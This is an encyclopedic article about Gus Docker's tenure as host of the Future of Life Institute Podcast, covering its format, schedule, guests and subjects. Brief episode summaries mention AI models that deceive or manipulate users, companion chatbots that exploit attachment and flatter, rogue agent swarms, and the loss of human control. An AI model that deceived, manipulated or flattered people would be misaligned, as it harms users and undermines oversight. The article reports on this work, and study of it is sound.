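# Gus Docker and the Future of Life Institute Podcast since 2022

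## Who Gus Docker is and how Docker came to host the show

Gus Docker is the host and director of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, an interview show about the risks and opportunities of powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Docker took over from Lucas Perry in October 2022. Docker had previously run the Utilitarian Podcast, a smaller show of long conversations about ethics, consciousness and the future, which released fourteen episodes between August 2020 and March 2022.

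The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which produces the podcast, is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It makes grants, does policy work and runs public campaigns. FLI says it is best known for the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for AI research and its governance that grew out of a 2017 conference in California. By December 2026 it was campaigning under the slogan "Fighting for a human future", and its recent projects included an AI Safety Index and a Pro-Human AI Declaration. FLI describes the podcast as a weekly conversation with researchers, philosophers and other experts on AI safety, biotechnology and humanity's long-term survival. It has declared positions on many of the questions Docker asks his guests, some of whom work for FLI.

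The Future of Life Institute (FLI) staff profile, *Gus Docker*, gives Docker's title as "Podcast Host & Director". According to the profile, Docker's subjects at the University of Copenhagen were philosophy and computer science. The profile also mentions Docker's involvement in Effective Altruism Denmark, part of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. FLI's profile of Docker on the podcast's own site repeats the title and the studies. The show notes for Docker's guest appearance on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast* reuse the staff biography. None of the three gives dates, a degree or any job before FLI. Docker's earlier podcast is a better guide to the interests Docker brought to the job.

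### The Utilitarian Podcast

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Docker's stated aim was to hold "in-depth conversations about science and philosophy from a utilitarian perspective". The page for Docker's *The Ethics of Aliens* (2021), one of the episodes, also carries the full run:

| Date | Guest | Subject | Length (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|
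| 29 Aug 2020 | Sharon Hewitt Rawlette | The feeling of value | 1:59 |
| 6 Oct 2020 | Anders Sandberg | Grand futures | 3:00 |
| 24 Nov 2020 | Torbjörn Tännsjö | Utilitarian intuitions | 2:50 |
| 14 Dec 2020 | Simon Rosenqvist | Knowing what we should do | 2:16 |
| 30 Jan 2021 | Andrés Gómez Emilsson | The future of consciousness | 4:15 |
| 22 Mar 2021 | Kent Berridge | The science of pleasure | 0:52 |
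| 27 Mar 2021 | Michael Huemer | Building a worldview | 3:06 |
| 7 May 2021 | Milan Cirkovic | The ethics of aliens | 3:03 |
| 27 Jul 2021 | Joseph Carlsmith | Creating utopia | 3:15 |
| 21 Oct 2021 | Krister Bykvist | Moral uncertainty | 2:42 |
| 21 Nov 2021 | Magnus Vinding | Reducing suffering | 2:00 |
| 2 Feb 2022 | Neil Sinhababu | Ethics and world government | 2:17 |
| 22 Feb 2022 | Bryan Caplan | Big ideas in economics | 1:10 |
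| 11 Mar 2022 | Samo Burja | The war in Ukraine | 0:29 |

Episodes averaged well over two hours. The longest, with Gómez Emilsson, opens with about an hour of the guest's lecture at Imperial College London, so the conversation itself was closer in length to the other episodes.

Docker began with the foundations of utilitarianism. Rawlette had written a book that grounds morality in "normative qualia," roughly the idea that the badness of pain is part of how pain feels, so people experience value directly. Docker's notes for the episode list the best argument against utilitarianism as a topic. Rosenqvist, who had just finished a doctorate at Uppsala University, discussed the problem of action guidance. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, including those millions of years away, nobody can work out which act is right, and the theory seems useless for making decisions.

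Docker also asked scientists what wellbeing is. Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, explained how wanting something differs from liking it and can occur without it. Gómez Emilsson, of the Qualia Research Institute, defended the symmetry theory of valence, a proposed explanation of why experiences feel good or bad. In the show notes for that interview, Docker reported asking "a number of critical questions": whether consciousness is too vague a concept for science, how it evolved, and how researchers can rely on people's reports of their own experience. The notes also include an appeal for donations to the institute, partly to pay for empirical tests of the theory.

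From the summer of 2021, the subjects broadened. One conversation was with Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and a doctoral student at Oxford. It covered whether people could create a utopia, then Carlsmith's work on the computational power of the brain and illusionism, the view that consciousness as people ordinarily understand it does not exist.

Bykvist, a philosopher at Stockholm University, had recently published a co-written book on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one does not know which moral theory is true. He and Docker discussed two difficulties that any answer faces. One is whether anything can count as evidence for a moral theory. The other is a regress, in which a person unsure about morality may be just as unsure about the rule for handling that uncertainty, and then about the rule for choosing that rule. They then discussed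 the impossibility theorems of population ethics, which are proofs that no way of ranking possible populations can satisfy certain conditions that each look hard to give up. Docker called the conversation "a nerdy philosophical discussion" and took care to introduce unfamiliar terms.

Vinding is a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, which published a summary of the episode. According to the center, Vinding argued for suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering, and explored what these views imply for people, animals and possibly artificial minds. Vinding also argued that progress in AI would probably be gradual and spread across many actors, rather than a sudden, concentrated "intelligence explosion". The episode notes in the Apple Podcasts listing for Docker's *Utilitarian* also include the question of why humanity gained power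 over the Earth. A familiar argument for a sudden AI takeover is that humans dominate chimpanzees through a modest edge in intelligence, and that a machine with a similar edge over humans would dominate humans in turn. Docker's notes link to an essay by Vinding on that analogy and to a reading list against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Docker and Sinhababu, a philosopher in Singapore, discussed world government as a way to solve collective action problems and so lower the risk of human extinction. Docker asked whether creating such a government would itself be dangerous, since it might turn totalitarian. The conversation with Burja, founder of the geopolitical analysis firm Bismarck Analysis, came about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They discussed sanctions, European rearmament, possible diplomatic settlements and how to avoid nuclear war. This was the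 last episode listed, and the only one Docker devoted to a current event.

According to Docker's notes, AI came up in at least six of the fourteen conversations. Sandberg discussed scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Rosenqvist talked about consciousness in machines, and Bykvist briefly discussed whether the mathematics of moral uncertainty might help AI safety research. Gómez Emilsson, Vinding and Caplan also discussed AI. None of the six conversations was mainly about AI. The Sandberg episode, Docker's second, also covered why the world puts too little effort into preventing catastrophes. So Docker was already discussing much of FLI's subject matter before joining FLI, though as one branch of moral philosophy.

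The show had modest resources. In July 2021 Docker announced a website with full transcripts of selected episodes, which a donor named James Evans had paid for. Docker published an email address for criticism and, in the Sinhababu episode, warned listeners that "the sound quality on my side is not the best". The Apple listing has a single rating, which is only weak evidence of a small audience, since few listeners leave ratings.

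Larger support came from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the effective altruism movement. *September-December 2021*, a report on the fund's grants by Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, lists $54,000 to Docker as "general support" for the podcast, to cover Docker's work and some equipment. Chi Nguyen, a guest manager at the fund, evaluated the application and briefly explained that the podcast discusses topics that matter to both utilitarianism and effective altruism, citing the Sandberg, Berridge and Rawlette episodes as examples. Nguyen's only stated reservation was that effective altruism "is not the same as utilitarian thinking". The entry gives no audience figures, and it doesn't assess Docker's track record or explain what would have made Nguyen more enthusiastic, though the managers did both for some other grants in the round.

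Docker's grant was about one and a half times the average for the round, in which the fund made 68 grants worth $2.4 million. But the managers accepted 78.5% of applications, a rate they called somewhat higher than usual, so approval alone was not a strong endorsement. They gave 31 January 2022 as the payout date. Docker released three more episodes in the following six weeks, the last ones listed. The grant entry sets no end date or number of episodes, so one cannot conclude much from how few followed.

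### The handover in 2022

FLI had changed hosts before. In its *FLI October 2019 Newsletter* (2019), the institute thanked Ariel Conn, who had hosted the show for several years, and announced that Lucas Perry, then host of FLI's separate AI Alignment Podcast, would take over.

Perry's last episode as host, an interview with Daniela and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, came out on 4 March 2022. He introduces the show by name at the start of FLI's transcript, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. PodM8, a podcast directory, lists no episodes between 4 March and 6 October 2022, a gap of seven months. Docker's own show stopped one week after Perry's last episode. There is no public record of how FLI recruited Docker or whether the two pauses were related.

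Docker's first episode, on 6 October, was *Philip Reiner on nuclear command, control, and communications* (2022), whose abstract introduces Docker as the "new host". Reiner's organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, posted a notice under the same title that also names Docker as host. According to the notice, the two discussed how nuclear command systems work, how they might fail and how to improve them. FLI's *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter, Asteroids, Volcanoes, and the Future of Humanity* (2022) followed a week later, and its transcript begins with Docker welcoming listeners to the show.

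The Future of Life Institute announced "The re-launch of our podcast" on 11 November, five weeks after the new run began, in its *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022), which went to more than 24,000 subscribers. The issue led with an open letter against reckless nuclear escalation. In the same weeks, the podcast's first three episodes after the break all dealt with nuclear weapons or nuclear winter. Docker had raised the nuclear danger with Burja in March.

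These dates have to come from the episodes themselves, because Docker's author page on FLI's podcast site includes older interviews. Among them are 2021 conversations with the investor Jaan Tallinn and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which FLI released while Perry was host. Relying on that page would put the start of Docker's tenure more than a year too early.

### The present host

Docker was still the host and director in August 2026, according to both of FLI's profiles. FLI released at least nine more episodes between late September and early December 2026. The first two were *Can Humans Still Control AI-Assisted Kill Chains?*, with Katrina Manson, on 25 September, and *Visualizing Moloch*, about a short film by Tom Cozens on the AI race, on 29 September. *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)* came out on 13 November, and the newest episode,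 *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, with FLI's Anthony Aguirre, came out on 2 December.

FLI's pages for the Tegmark and Aguirre episodes name neither an interviewer nor a new host. Who conducted the interviews is somewhat uncertain because FLI also uses the feed for other people's material, such as an interview that Ryan Kidd of the training program MATS gave to another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*. The August profiles therefore remain the latest direct evidence that Docker is the host.

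## How the podcast is made and how its format changed

Docker took over a show that had already been through several formats. In 2019 FLI had at least three podcast strands. Ariel Conn hosted the monthly FLI Podcast, Lucas Perry hosted the AI Alignment Podcast, about how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and a series called *Not Cool* covered climate change. FLI counts 29 episodes of the AI Alignment Podcast between 2018 and 2020, and 27 of *Not Cool* between September and November 2019. This helps explain why Play Podcasts' directory page for the show lists 2019 as its busiest year, with 55 episodes.

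### The show under Conn and Perry

The Future of Life Institute's 2019 episode on AI in China, *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, is a good example of the format under Conn. Conn's guests, Helen Toner and Elsa Kania, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Each of Conn's monthly episodes had a theme, and Conn told listeners that Perry had also brought on guests to discuss that month's theme "by sheer coincidence". FLI posted a one-paragraph summary, a list of nine topics, seven references and a full transcript.

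The transcript lets a reader tell the host's views from the guests'. Conn began with the Beijing AI Principles, a newly released set of ethical guidelines, and said they seemed among the strongest Conn had seen. Kania was encouraged by them but doubted they were strong, because she saw no clear way to enforce them. She also pointed to the Chinese government's use of facial recognition against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. Conn then asked whether the government had signed on to the principles. FLI's summary of the episode includes none of this exchange.

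By the time Perry was the only host, the notes had become more detailed. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast*, another directory, reproduces them for 2020 and 2021. A typical entry had a list of topics, a timed list of questions, a link to a feedback survey and an appeal for donations. The timed list for a 1-hour-41-minute conversation with the computer scientist Bart Selman has 32 entries, many of them full questions, such as "Is AI a zero sum game?" Episodes still went out under the AI Alignment Podcast name in September 2020, but after that Perry's interviews appeared as the FLI Podcast.

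### An episode page in 2026

*Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)*, released on 29 April 2026, is typical of the current format. The entry in the Future of Life Institute's feed, the file from which podcast apps load new episodes, has these parts:

- a title that ends with the guest's name in parentheses
- a video on YouTube and a separate audio player
- a summary of about 80 words, which introduces Wildeford as head of policy at the AI Policy Network and lists the subjects of the conversation
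- one link, to Wildeford's blog
- nine timed chapters, from a preview of about a minute to "Forecasting with AI"
- a production credit for a company called aipodcast.ing
- links to the show's accounts and to Docker's own Twitter account

The entry has no transcript and no list of references. Several of the other parts are older than Docker's tenure. The directories and FLI's own pages give approximate dates for each change:

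| Feature | Latest known episode before the change | Earliest known episode after it |
|---|---|---|
| Timed list of topics added | 2019 (Toner and Kania) | 18 Aug 2020 |
| Video added | 16 Sep 2020 | 30 Sep 2020 |
| Guest's name moved to parentheses at the end of the title | 19 Dec 2024 | 13 Mar 2025 |
| Preview added at the start | 19 Dec 2024 | 4 Apr 2025 |
| aipodcast.ing credit added | 22 Aug 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 |
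| Full transcript dropped | 13 Oct 2022 | 25 Apr 2025 |

Episodes only occasionally had video at first. According to MyPodcastData, Perry's notes linked to a video version of almost every episode from July 2021. Docker's notes from late 2022 have no such links, but 12 of the 13 items in FLI's feed between December 2025 and April 2026 have a video.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was still publishing transcripts for Docker's second episode, a week after the change of host. By April 2025, at least some episode pages had none. *Inside China's AI Strategy* (2025), an interview with Jeffrey Ding, came out that month with a video, a summary and timestamps, but no transcript. None of the 13 items in the later feed has one, and neither does FLI's page for the episode of 2 December 2026, though that page contains little beyond a title and a date. Some older transcripts are still online. FLI's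 main website has the one for the Toner and Kania episode, but the copy of the episode on its newer podcast site doesn't include it.

This makes the recent episodes harder to study. In Docker's first months, many of the timed entries were questions, such as "Should we prepare for a nuclear winter?" and "Why does the world have so many nuclear weapons?" from the October 2022 interview with the climate scientist Alan Robock. The chapter labels for the Wildeford episode, such as "Robotics and labor", give the subject but not the question. The summary attributes one claim to Wildeford, that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology, and introduces most of the other subjects with "we examine" or "we also cover". Anyone who wants to know what Docker asked, or whether Docker agreed with an answer, has to listen to the recording.

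The titles need similar care. Like Perry, Docker mostly named the guest and the subject in his titles until late 2024, as in "Sean Carroll on Consciousness". Many of the newer titles state the guest's argument without attribution, as in *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*, so they are poor evidence of what Docker believes. Nine of the 13 titles in the feed begin with "How", "Why" or "What".

The company aipodcast.ing is credited as the show's producer and seems to handle at least part of its web publishing. The notes for the first episode with the credit, an interview with the economist Basil Halperin, list a website for the show on the company's domain. By November 2025 the notes linked to an FLI address instead. The company also stores the cover images for most of the recent episodes. It isn't clear what else it does for the show, or who edits the recordings, writes the summaries or chooses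 the chapters.

The written notes also contain small errors in names. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler appears as "Stephen" in the summary of the December 2025 episode, and Deric Cheng of the Windfall Trust appears as "Derek" in a chapter label.

### How often episodes come out and how long they are

The Future of Life Institute describes the podcast, hosted by Gus Docker, as weekly, but the publication dates match that description only for some periods. The table below counts everything in the feed, including items that Docker did not record. The figures for autumn 2026 come from the lists of recent episodes on the page for the 2 December episode and in the Future of Life Institute's *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*.

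| Period | Episodes | Average gap | Median length (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Jan to 2 Nov 2021 (Perry) | 17 | 19 days | 1:35 |
| 6 Oct 2022 to 12 Jan 2023 (Docker's first months) | 15 | 7 days | 0:48 |
| 7 Jan to 12 Jun 2026 | 15 | 11 days | 1:13 |
| 23 Sep to 2 Dec 2026 | at least 10 | 8 days | not published |

For the first 15 weeks of Docker's tenure, an episode came out every Thursday, including the Thursday between Christmas and New Year. These episodes were about half as long as Perry's had been the year before, and much shorter than those of Docker's Utilitarian Podcast.

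One reason is that several guests appeared in two or three consecutive episodes. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Anders Sandberg each had three, and the economist Robin Hanson had two. Some of these episodes end with a short chapter called "The next episode". Sandberg's three add up to 2 hours 51 minutes, close to the length of the three-hour conversation Docker released with him in 2020. So Docker was still talking to some guests at length, but releasing the conversations in weekly parts.

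There is little evidence for the rest of 2023. Play Podcasts dates one episode to 27 April 2023 and lists its length as 1 hour 17 minutes, longer than any in the first run, when episodes lasted about an hour or less. One episode is not enough to show how regular the schedule was. A December 2024 conversation with Nathan Labenz about progress in AI ran for 3 hours 20 minutes.

In the first half of 2026, the show was closer to fortnightly than weekly. Episodes came out on 20 March and on 2, 17 and 29 April, and three more followed in May. Excluding two items that were not interviews by Docker, episodes from January to mid-June were 13 days apart on average and had a median length of 1 hour 12 minutes. The interviews ranged from 54 minutes to 1 hour 44 minutes.

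The pace then rose again, and at least ten episodes appeared in the ten weeks from 23 September to 2 December, including three in the first week. The schedule was still uneven, with a 17-day gap between 27 October and 13 November. FLI has not announced a reason for the faster pace. The description "each week" was therefore accurate for Docker's first months and nearly accurate for late 2026, but not for the first half of 2026.

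Play Podcasts calculates a median episode length of 1 hour 5 minutes over the show's whole history and calls the schedule "fortnightly". Its count of 269 episodes in June 2026 is less reliable, because MyPodcastData already listed 268 when the newest episode was from December 2025, and another 15 came out in the following months. Either some episodes are no longer in the feed or one of the counts is wrong.

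### Material that Docker did not record

The author field in FLI's feed is not a reliable way to count Docker's interviews. It lists Docker for all 13 items between December 2025 and April 2026, including two that are not Docker's interviews.

FLI released the Ryan Kidd interview from *The Cognitive Revolution* on 6 February 2026 as *Can AI Do Our Alignment Homework?* FLI's notes list Labenz as the host, so the questions about when AGI might arrive and whether AI models deceive their users are his.

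The other is *AI vs Cancer*, an audio version of an essay by Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist who directs FLI's Futures Program. The show released it on 16 March 2026. It has no video and lasts 2 hours 43 minutes, longer than any other item in the feed that spring. Four days later the show released *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, a conventional interview with Javorsky about the essay.

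Javorsky had also conducted interviews for the show. According to MyPodcastData, the last two episodes of the first weekly run, on 5 and 12 January 2023, were "special" episodes in which Javorsky questioned Sean Ekins about the dangers and regulation of AI drug discovery. The notes name no substitute host for the other 13 episodes in the run.

The host is less clear in two other cases. *Imagine A World*, an eight-part series from September and October 2023, explores how humanity might reach 2045 without a climate disaster, a major war or serious harm from AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists it as a separate series, so its episodes should not count as Docker's interviews unless the recordings show otherwise. The other case is an episode listed on Apple Podcasts as *Christian Nunes on Deepfakes (with Max Tegmark)*. The title suggests that Tegmark, FLI's president, conducted the interview,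 but the notes don't confirm it, and in more recent titles "with" introduces the guest.

FLI also collaborates on a separate podcast with the Elders, a group of former world leaders, and the magazine *Foreign Policy*, according to the Elders' announcement, *ProHuman*. In each episode, one of the Elders questions AI experts about how to govern the technology. The announcement mentions no role for Docker.

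The feed carried mixed material before Docker. In February 2021, Perry used it to release a conversation with the psychologist John Prendergast about non-dual awareness, a state in which people lose the sense of a separate self. In his notes, Perry called the conversation a special release and "not an FLI Podcast".

### How many people listen

The show's reach is unknown. FLI's show and episode pages, Play Podcasts and MyPodcastData give no figures for downloads, subscribers or video views. The number on many of FLI's podcast pages, "70,000+" by December 2026, refers to readers of the institute's newsletter.

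Listener reviews don't help much either. In September 2025, *Latest Episodes*, the show's page on the main Future of Life Institute website, still carried enthusiastic reviews. Three praised Perry by name, and none mentioned Docker.

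## Which guests and subjects the show has covered

In Docker's first three months as host, the show divided its time among nuclear weapons, AI and the distant future of humanity. By 2026 every interview on record was about AI, most often its effect on relationships, families and culture.

The table counts 58 interviews by main subject. They come from five periods for which FLI or the podcast directories list the episodes in order. It leaves out 2023 and recordings other people made for their own shows.

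| Main subject | Oct–Dec 2022 | Apr–Sep 2024 | Sep–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Sep–Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting AI progress | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI testing, control and security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI governance and the conduct of AI companies | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Work, wealth and power | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Relationships, families and culture | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
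| Nuclear weapons, war and pandemics | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long-term future and other subjects | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 10 |

Six of the 13 interviews from late 2022 and four of the 11 from 2024 were not mainly about AI, but all 34 since September 2025 were. The samples are small, and the 13 interviews from 2022 featured only seven guests, so one guest could add two or three interviews to a row. Some interviews could also fit in more than one row. For example, Samuel Hammond's interview in August 2024 covered both the pace of AI progress and how governments should respond to it. Eight of the ten interviews from autumn 2026 were classified by title alone.

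The Future of Life Institute's labels are too broad to show the change. In its early 2026 feed, the institute puts an argument for banning superintelligence and an interview about emotional attachment to chatbots under the same heading, "Existential Risk".

### Forecasting

Docker's early guests on forecasting mostly discussed when powerful AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra's first interview, in October 2022, covered "biological anchors", a method that starts from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. The forecaster uses these to estimate how much computing power it might take to train a comparable AI system, and then when somebody could afford that much. In early 2024 Katja Grace presented what the Future of Life Institute called the largest survey of AI researchers to date, including their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

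Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looked to financial markets instead. If people expected AI to make them much richer within a few years, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. They would also have less reason to save if they expected AI to kill them. Either belief should push up real interest rates, so low rates would suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon. The argument depends on investors being well informed. AI secrecy could leave them knowing less than the companies do, and the Future of Life Institute lists a chapter of the episode on that subject.

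In April 2026 Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, argued on the show that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. People who call AI a bubble think that investments in it will never earn back their cost. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularised the phrase "normal technology" for the view that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

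Wildeford and Docker discussed trends in benchmark scores, delays in adoption, and AI's effects on unemployment and productivity. Slow adoption is the best evidence for the "normal" view, because a capable model changes little until businesses reorganise around it. Cyberattacks fit that view less well, since an attacker can use a new model immediately. The longest chapter of the interview, about 15 minutes, covered the security implications of Anthropic's Mythos model.

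### Testing, control and security

Carina Prunkl, a researcher at the French institute Inria, explained why tests of AI systems lag behind the systems themselves. The systems' abilities are "jagged": a model may solve hard problems in mathematics and programming but fail at a simple task, so a good score in one area is weak evidence about another. Developers also run many tests before release, and these often miss how a system behaves once people use it. Meanwhile, rapid gains in capability increase the risk of misuse.

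Prunkl and Docker discussed layered safeguards, also known as defence in depth, which combine several imperfect protections in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The interview also shows how far social questions had spread into technical episodes. According to the chapter times in the Future of Life Institute's notes, they spent about 17 minutes on personal autonomy, the loss of skills and AI companions, and less than five on the loss of human control over AI.

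In August 2025 Esben Kran argued that securing AGI requires more than traditional cybersecurity. One of Kran's concerns was "sentware", malicious software that adapts and improves itself, which defences built to recognise known attacks would struggle to stop. Kran also discussed why private companies invest too little in security and proposed building protection into shared infrastructure, for example through rules for safe communication between AI agents.

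According to the Future of Life Institute, the conversation also covered how to oversee AI without creating a surveillance state. In one practical example, the internet company Cloudflare uses an "agent labyrinth" to lure unwanted bots into a maze of decoy pages. Another was DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in language models.

Two episodes in November 2026 dealt with swarms, which are large groups of AI agents. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the guest on *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*. Twelve days later, Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur and longtime critic of the race to build superintelligence, appeared on *What the Hugging Face Incident Reveals About AI Agent Swarms*. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. FLI's page presents the incident as evidence about agent swarms but doesn't describe what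 happened or make clear whether Tegmark discussed the same event.

### Governance

Charlie Bullock and Andrea Miotti, who appeared less than three months apart, gave very different advice to governments.

Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, defended "radical optionality", a response to the pacing problem, in which law usually trails technology. Waiting may mean acting too late, but nobody knows how AI will develop, so lawmakers who write detailed rules now may lock in the wrong ones. Under Bullock's proposal, governments would build the capacity to act later by funding evaluations, setting cybersecurity standards, hiring more technical staff and requiring companies to report what they are building.

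The chapter list includes several possible weaknesses of this plan: it might suit the industry by postponing binding rules, it needs political will, and a more capable government could misuse its new powers. Bullock and Docker also discussed whether federal law should override state laws on AI.

Miotti, founder of the nonprofit Control AI, wants a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. Miotti regards such systems as an extinction risk and compared the AI industry's lobbying with the history of tobacco regulation. The interview was partly a call to action. All five links in the episode notes lead to Control AI's pages, and the link for contacting lawmakers has a tag identifying visitors from the podcast.

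Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had given a fuller argument for a ban in September 2025. He argued that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can reliably predict or control the result. He added that engineers normally learn from failures, but a failed attempt to control a superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again.

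Bullock and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly on this last point. Keeping options open makes sense if warning signs will appear while governments can still respond. But if the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from, information gathered along the way may not help. Supporters of a ban face a different problem, because the ban has to bind rival countries, above all the United States and China.

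Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, discussed with Docker whether the United States and China are in an arms race. In his research, Ding distinguishes innovation (who invents a technology first) from diffusion (how widely it spreads through an economy). He argues that past great powers gained their lead mainly by spreading general technologies such as electricity across many industries. On that view, having the best model a few months early matters less than talk of a race implies. The Future of Life Institute's notes for the episode also list Chinese attitudes to AI safety, which affect whether the two countries could reach an agreement.

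Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, took up the possibility of an agreement in September 2026. FLI called the episode *What Would a US-China AI Deal Look Like?*

Several interviews in late 2025 were about AI companies. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that borrows tactics from animal rights campaigns and was one of several nonprofit critics that OpenAI subpoenaed. Johnston argued that outsiders need to see what these companies are doing as long as nobody has a technical solution to AI safety. Karl Koch, of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, discussed gaps in legal protection for employees who report dangers.

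### Nuclear weapons, war and pandemics

Five of Docker's first 13 episodes were about nuclear weapons or military AI. Two climate scientists, Brian Toon and Alan Robock, explained nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. According to the theory, even a war between India and Pakistan could cause famine in countries that took no part. Toon compared the effects with those of volcanoes and asteroid impacts, which also fill the atmosphere with particles. Robock's episode included about seven minutes on scepticism about the theory.

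Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, discussed how AI could make nuclear war more or less likely. AI could increase the risk by helping a country find an enemy's missile submarines. A country that can hide its missiles at sea has less reason to fire first, because it knows it could retaliate after an attack. Boulanin said a human should remain in the loop for nuclear decisions, but he and Docker also discussed automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgment, which can make human approval a weak safeguard.

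In April 2024 the journalist Annie Jacobsen described, second by second, how a nuclear war might unfold. In its notes, the Future of Life Institute emphasises how little time leaders would have to decide.

Two months later Christian Ruhl, of the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, spoke about preventing war between the United States and China. He and Docker discussed the security dilemma, in which each side arms for defence but alarms the other, which then arms further. Communication is one way out, and they spent 22 minutes on hotlines between governments. They also covered unofficial diplomacy and how to stop a war from escalating. They then turned to catastrophic biological risks and germicidal ultraviolet light, which can kill airborne viruses and bacteria indoors, and ended with about ten minutes on the collapse of ancient civilisations.

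After that, the sampled episodes hardly covered the subject until 25 September 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson discussed AI-assisted "kill chains", the steps by which a military finds, selects and strikes a target. The Future of Life Institute titled the episode *Can Humans Still Control AI-Assisted Kill Chains?*, returning to the issue Docker had discussed with Boulanin four years earlier.

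Of the 58 interviews, only Ruhl's and one with Li-Lian Ang, of the training organisation BlueDot Impact, gave much attention to pandemics. None was mainly about climate change, although directories still list it and biotechnology among the podcast's subjects.

### Work, wealth and power

Several guests argued that people could lose control of their future without a sudden AI takeover. Luke Drago, co-author of the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, compared AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue have less need for a productive, educated population and often neglect it. Drago argued that if AI did most of the work, companies and governments would likewise have less reason to invest in people.

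David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, extended the argument to politics under the name "gradual disempowerment". People have influence partly because states and employers need their labour. He argued that once that need is gone, even property rights could erode, and aligning AI with humanity might become unpopular. Deric Cheng, of the Windfall Trust, discussed possible remedies in January 2026, including new tax and welfare systems that would give people economic security without a job.

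### Relationships, families and culture

The biggest change in 2026 was the show's coverage of AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Zak Stein, who studies child development and education, sees them as a more intimate successor to social media. He said social media companies competed for people's attention, while humanlike AI can exploit attachment, the system that bonds children to their parents and adults to one another. Stein also warned of "cognitive atrophy", a decline in mental skills that people stop using. He called for redesigned education and tools to protect people from manipulation.

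Claire Boine, an assistant professor at the European University Institute, concentrated on the business model of companion apps. Many are free at first and charge for extra features, so a company earns more from users who become attached. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Boine discussed the risks for children and teenagers, gaps in European and American law, and how the apps' design can foster dependency.

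Michael Toscano, of the Institute for Family Studies, argued that chatbots are rivals to the family, a socially conservative argument that is rare elsewhere in the sample. He said a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm children, because parents and friends get tired or annoyed, and a child who mostly talks to a machine may get less practice in dealing with that. Drawing on Catholic social teaching, he suggested that society as a whole may need to govern the technology, since a single family has little power over it.

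Two more interviews on the psychology of AI followed in October. Docker spoke first with Sherry Turkle, a sociologist known for her work on people's relationships with computers, and then with Meia Chita-Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, who discussed flattering chatbots, emotional manipulation and delusional thinking. One chapter of the Chita-Tegmark interview is titled "Usage patterns and lack of data". The lack of data is an important limit on all of these arguments, because researchers can describe how an AI companion might cause harm more easily than they can measure how often it does.

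The show also began covering films that autumn. Tom Cozens discussed his short film *Moloch*, named after an ancient god that some writers use as a symbol of destructive competition, in which everyone would be better off slowing down but nobody can risk doing so alone. The episode's show notes give as much space to filmmaking as to AI, including the influence of the silent film *Metropolis* and the difficulty of putting AI agents on screen. A week later, the Future of Life Institute released *Delisted*, about Michael Patrick Clarkson's film on "AI-powered social erasure".

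### Who gets invited

FLI campaigns for limits on AI, so a listener might worry that its podcast favours guests who support such limits. Listeners could then mistake agreement among those guests for agreement among experts in general.

The 23 interviews counted for 2026 had 22 guests, because Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, appeared twice. Aguirre, Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Emilia Javorsky work for FLI or helped found it. Together with Miotti, whose organisation exists to campaign against superintelligence, they gave six of the interviews, about a quarter. A looser count would also include Leahy, Wildeford, Toscano and Oly Sourbut, who works for the related Future of Life Foundation, bringing the group to nine. The other 13 guests include academics, journalists, filmmakers and a specialist at a British government research agency.

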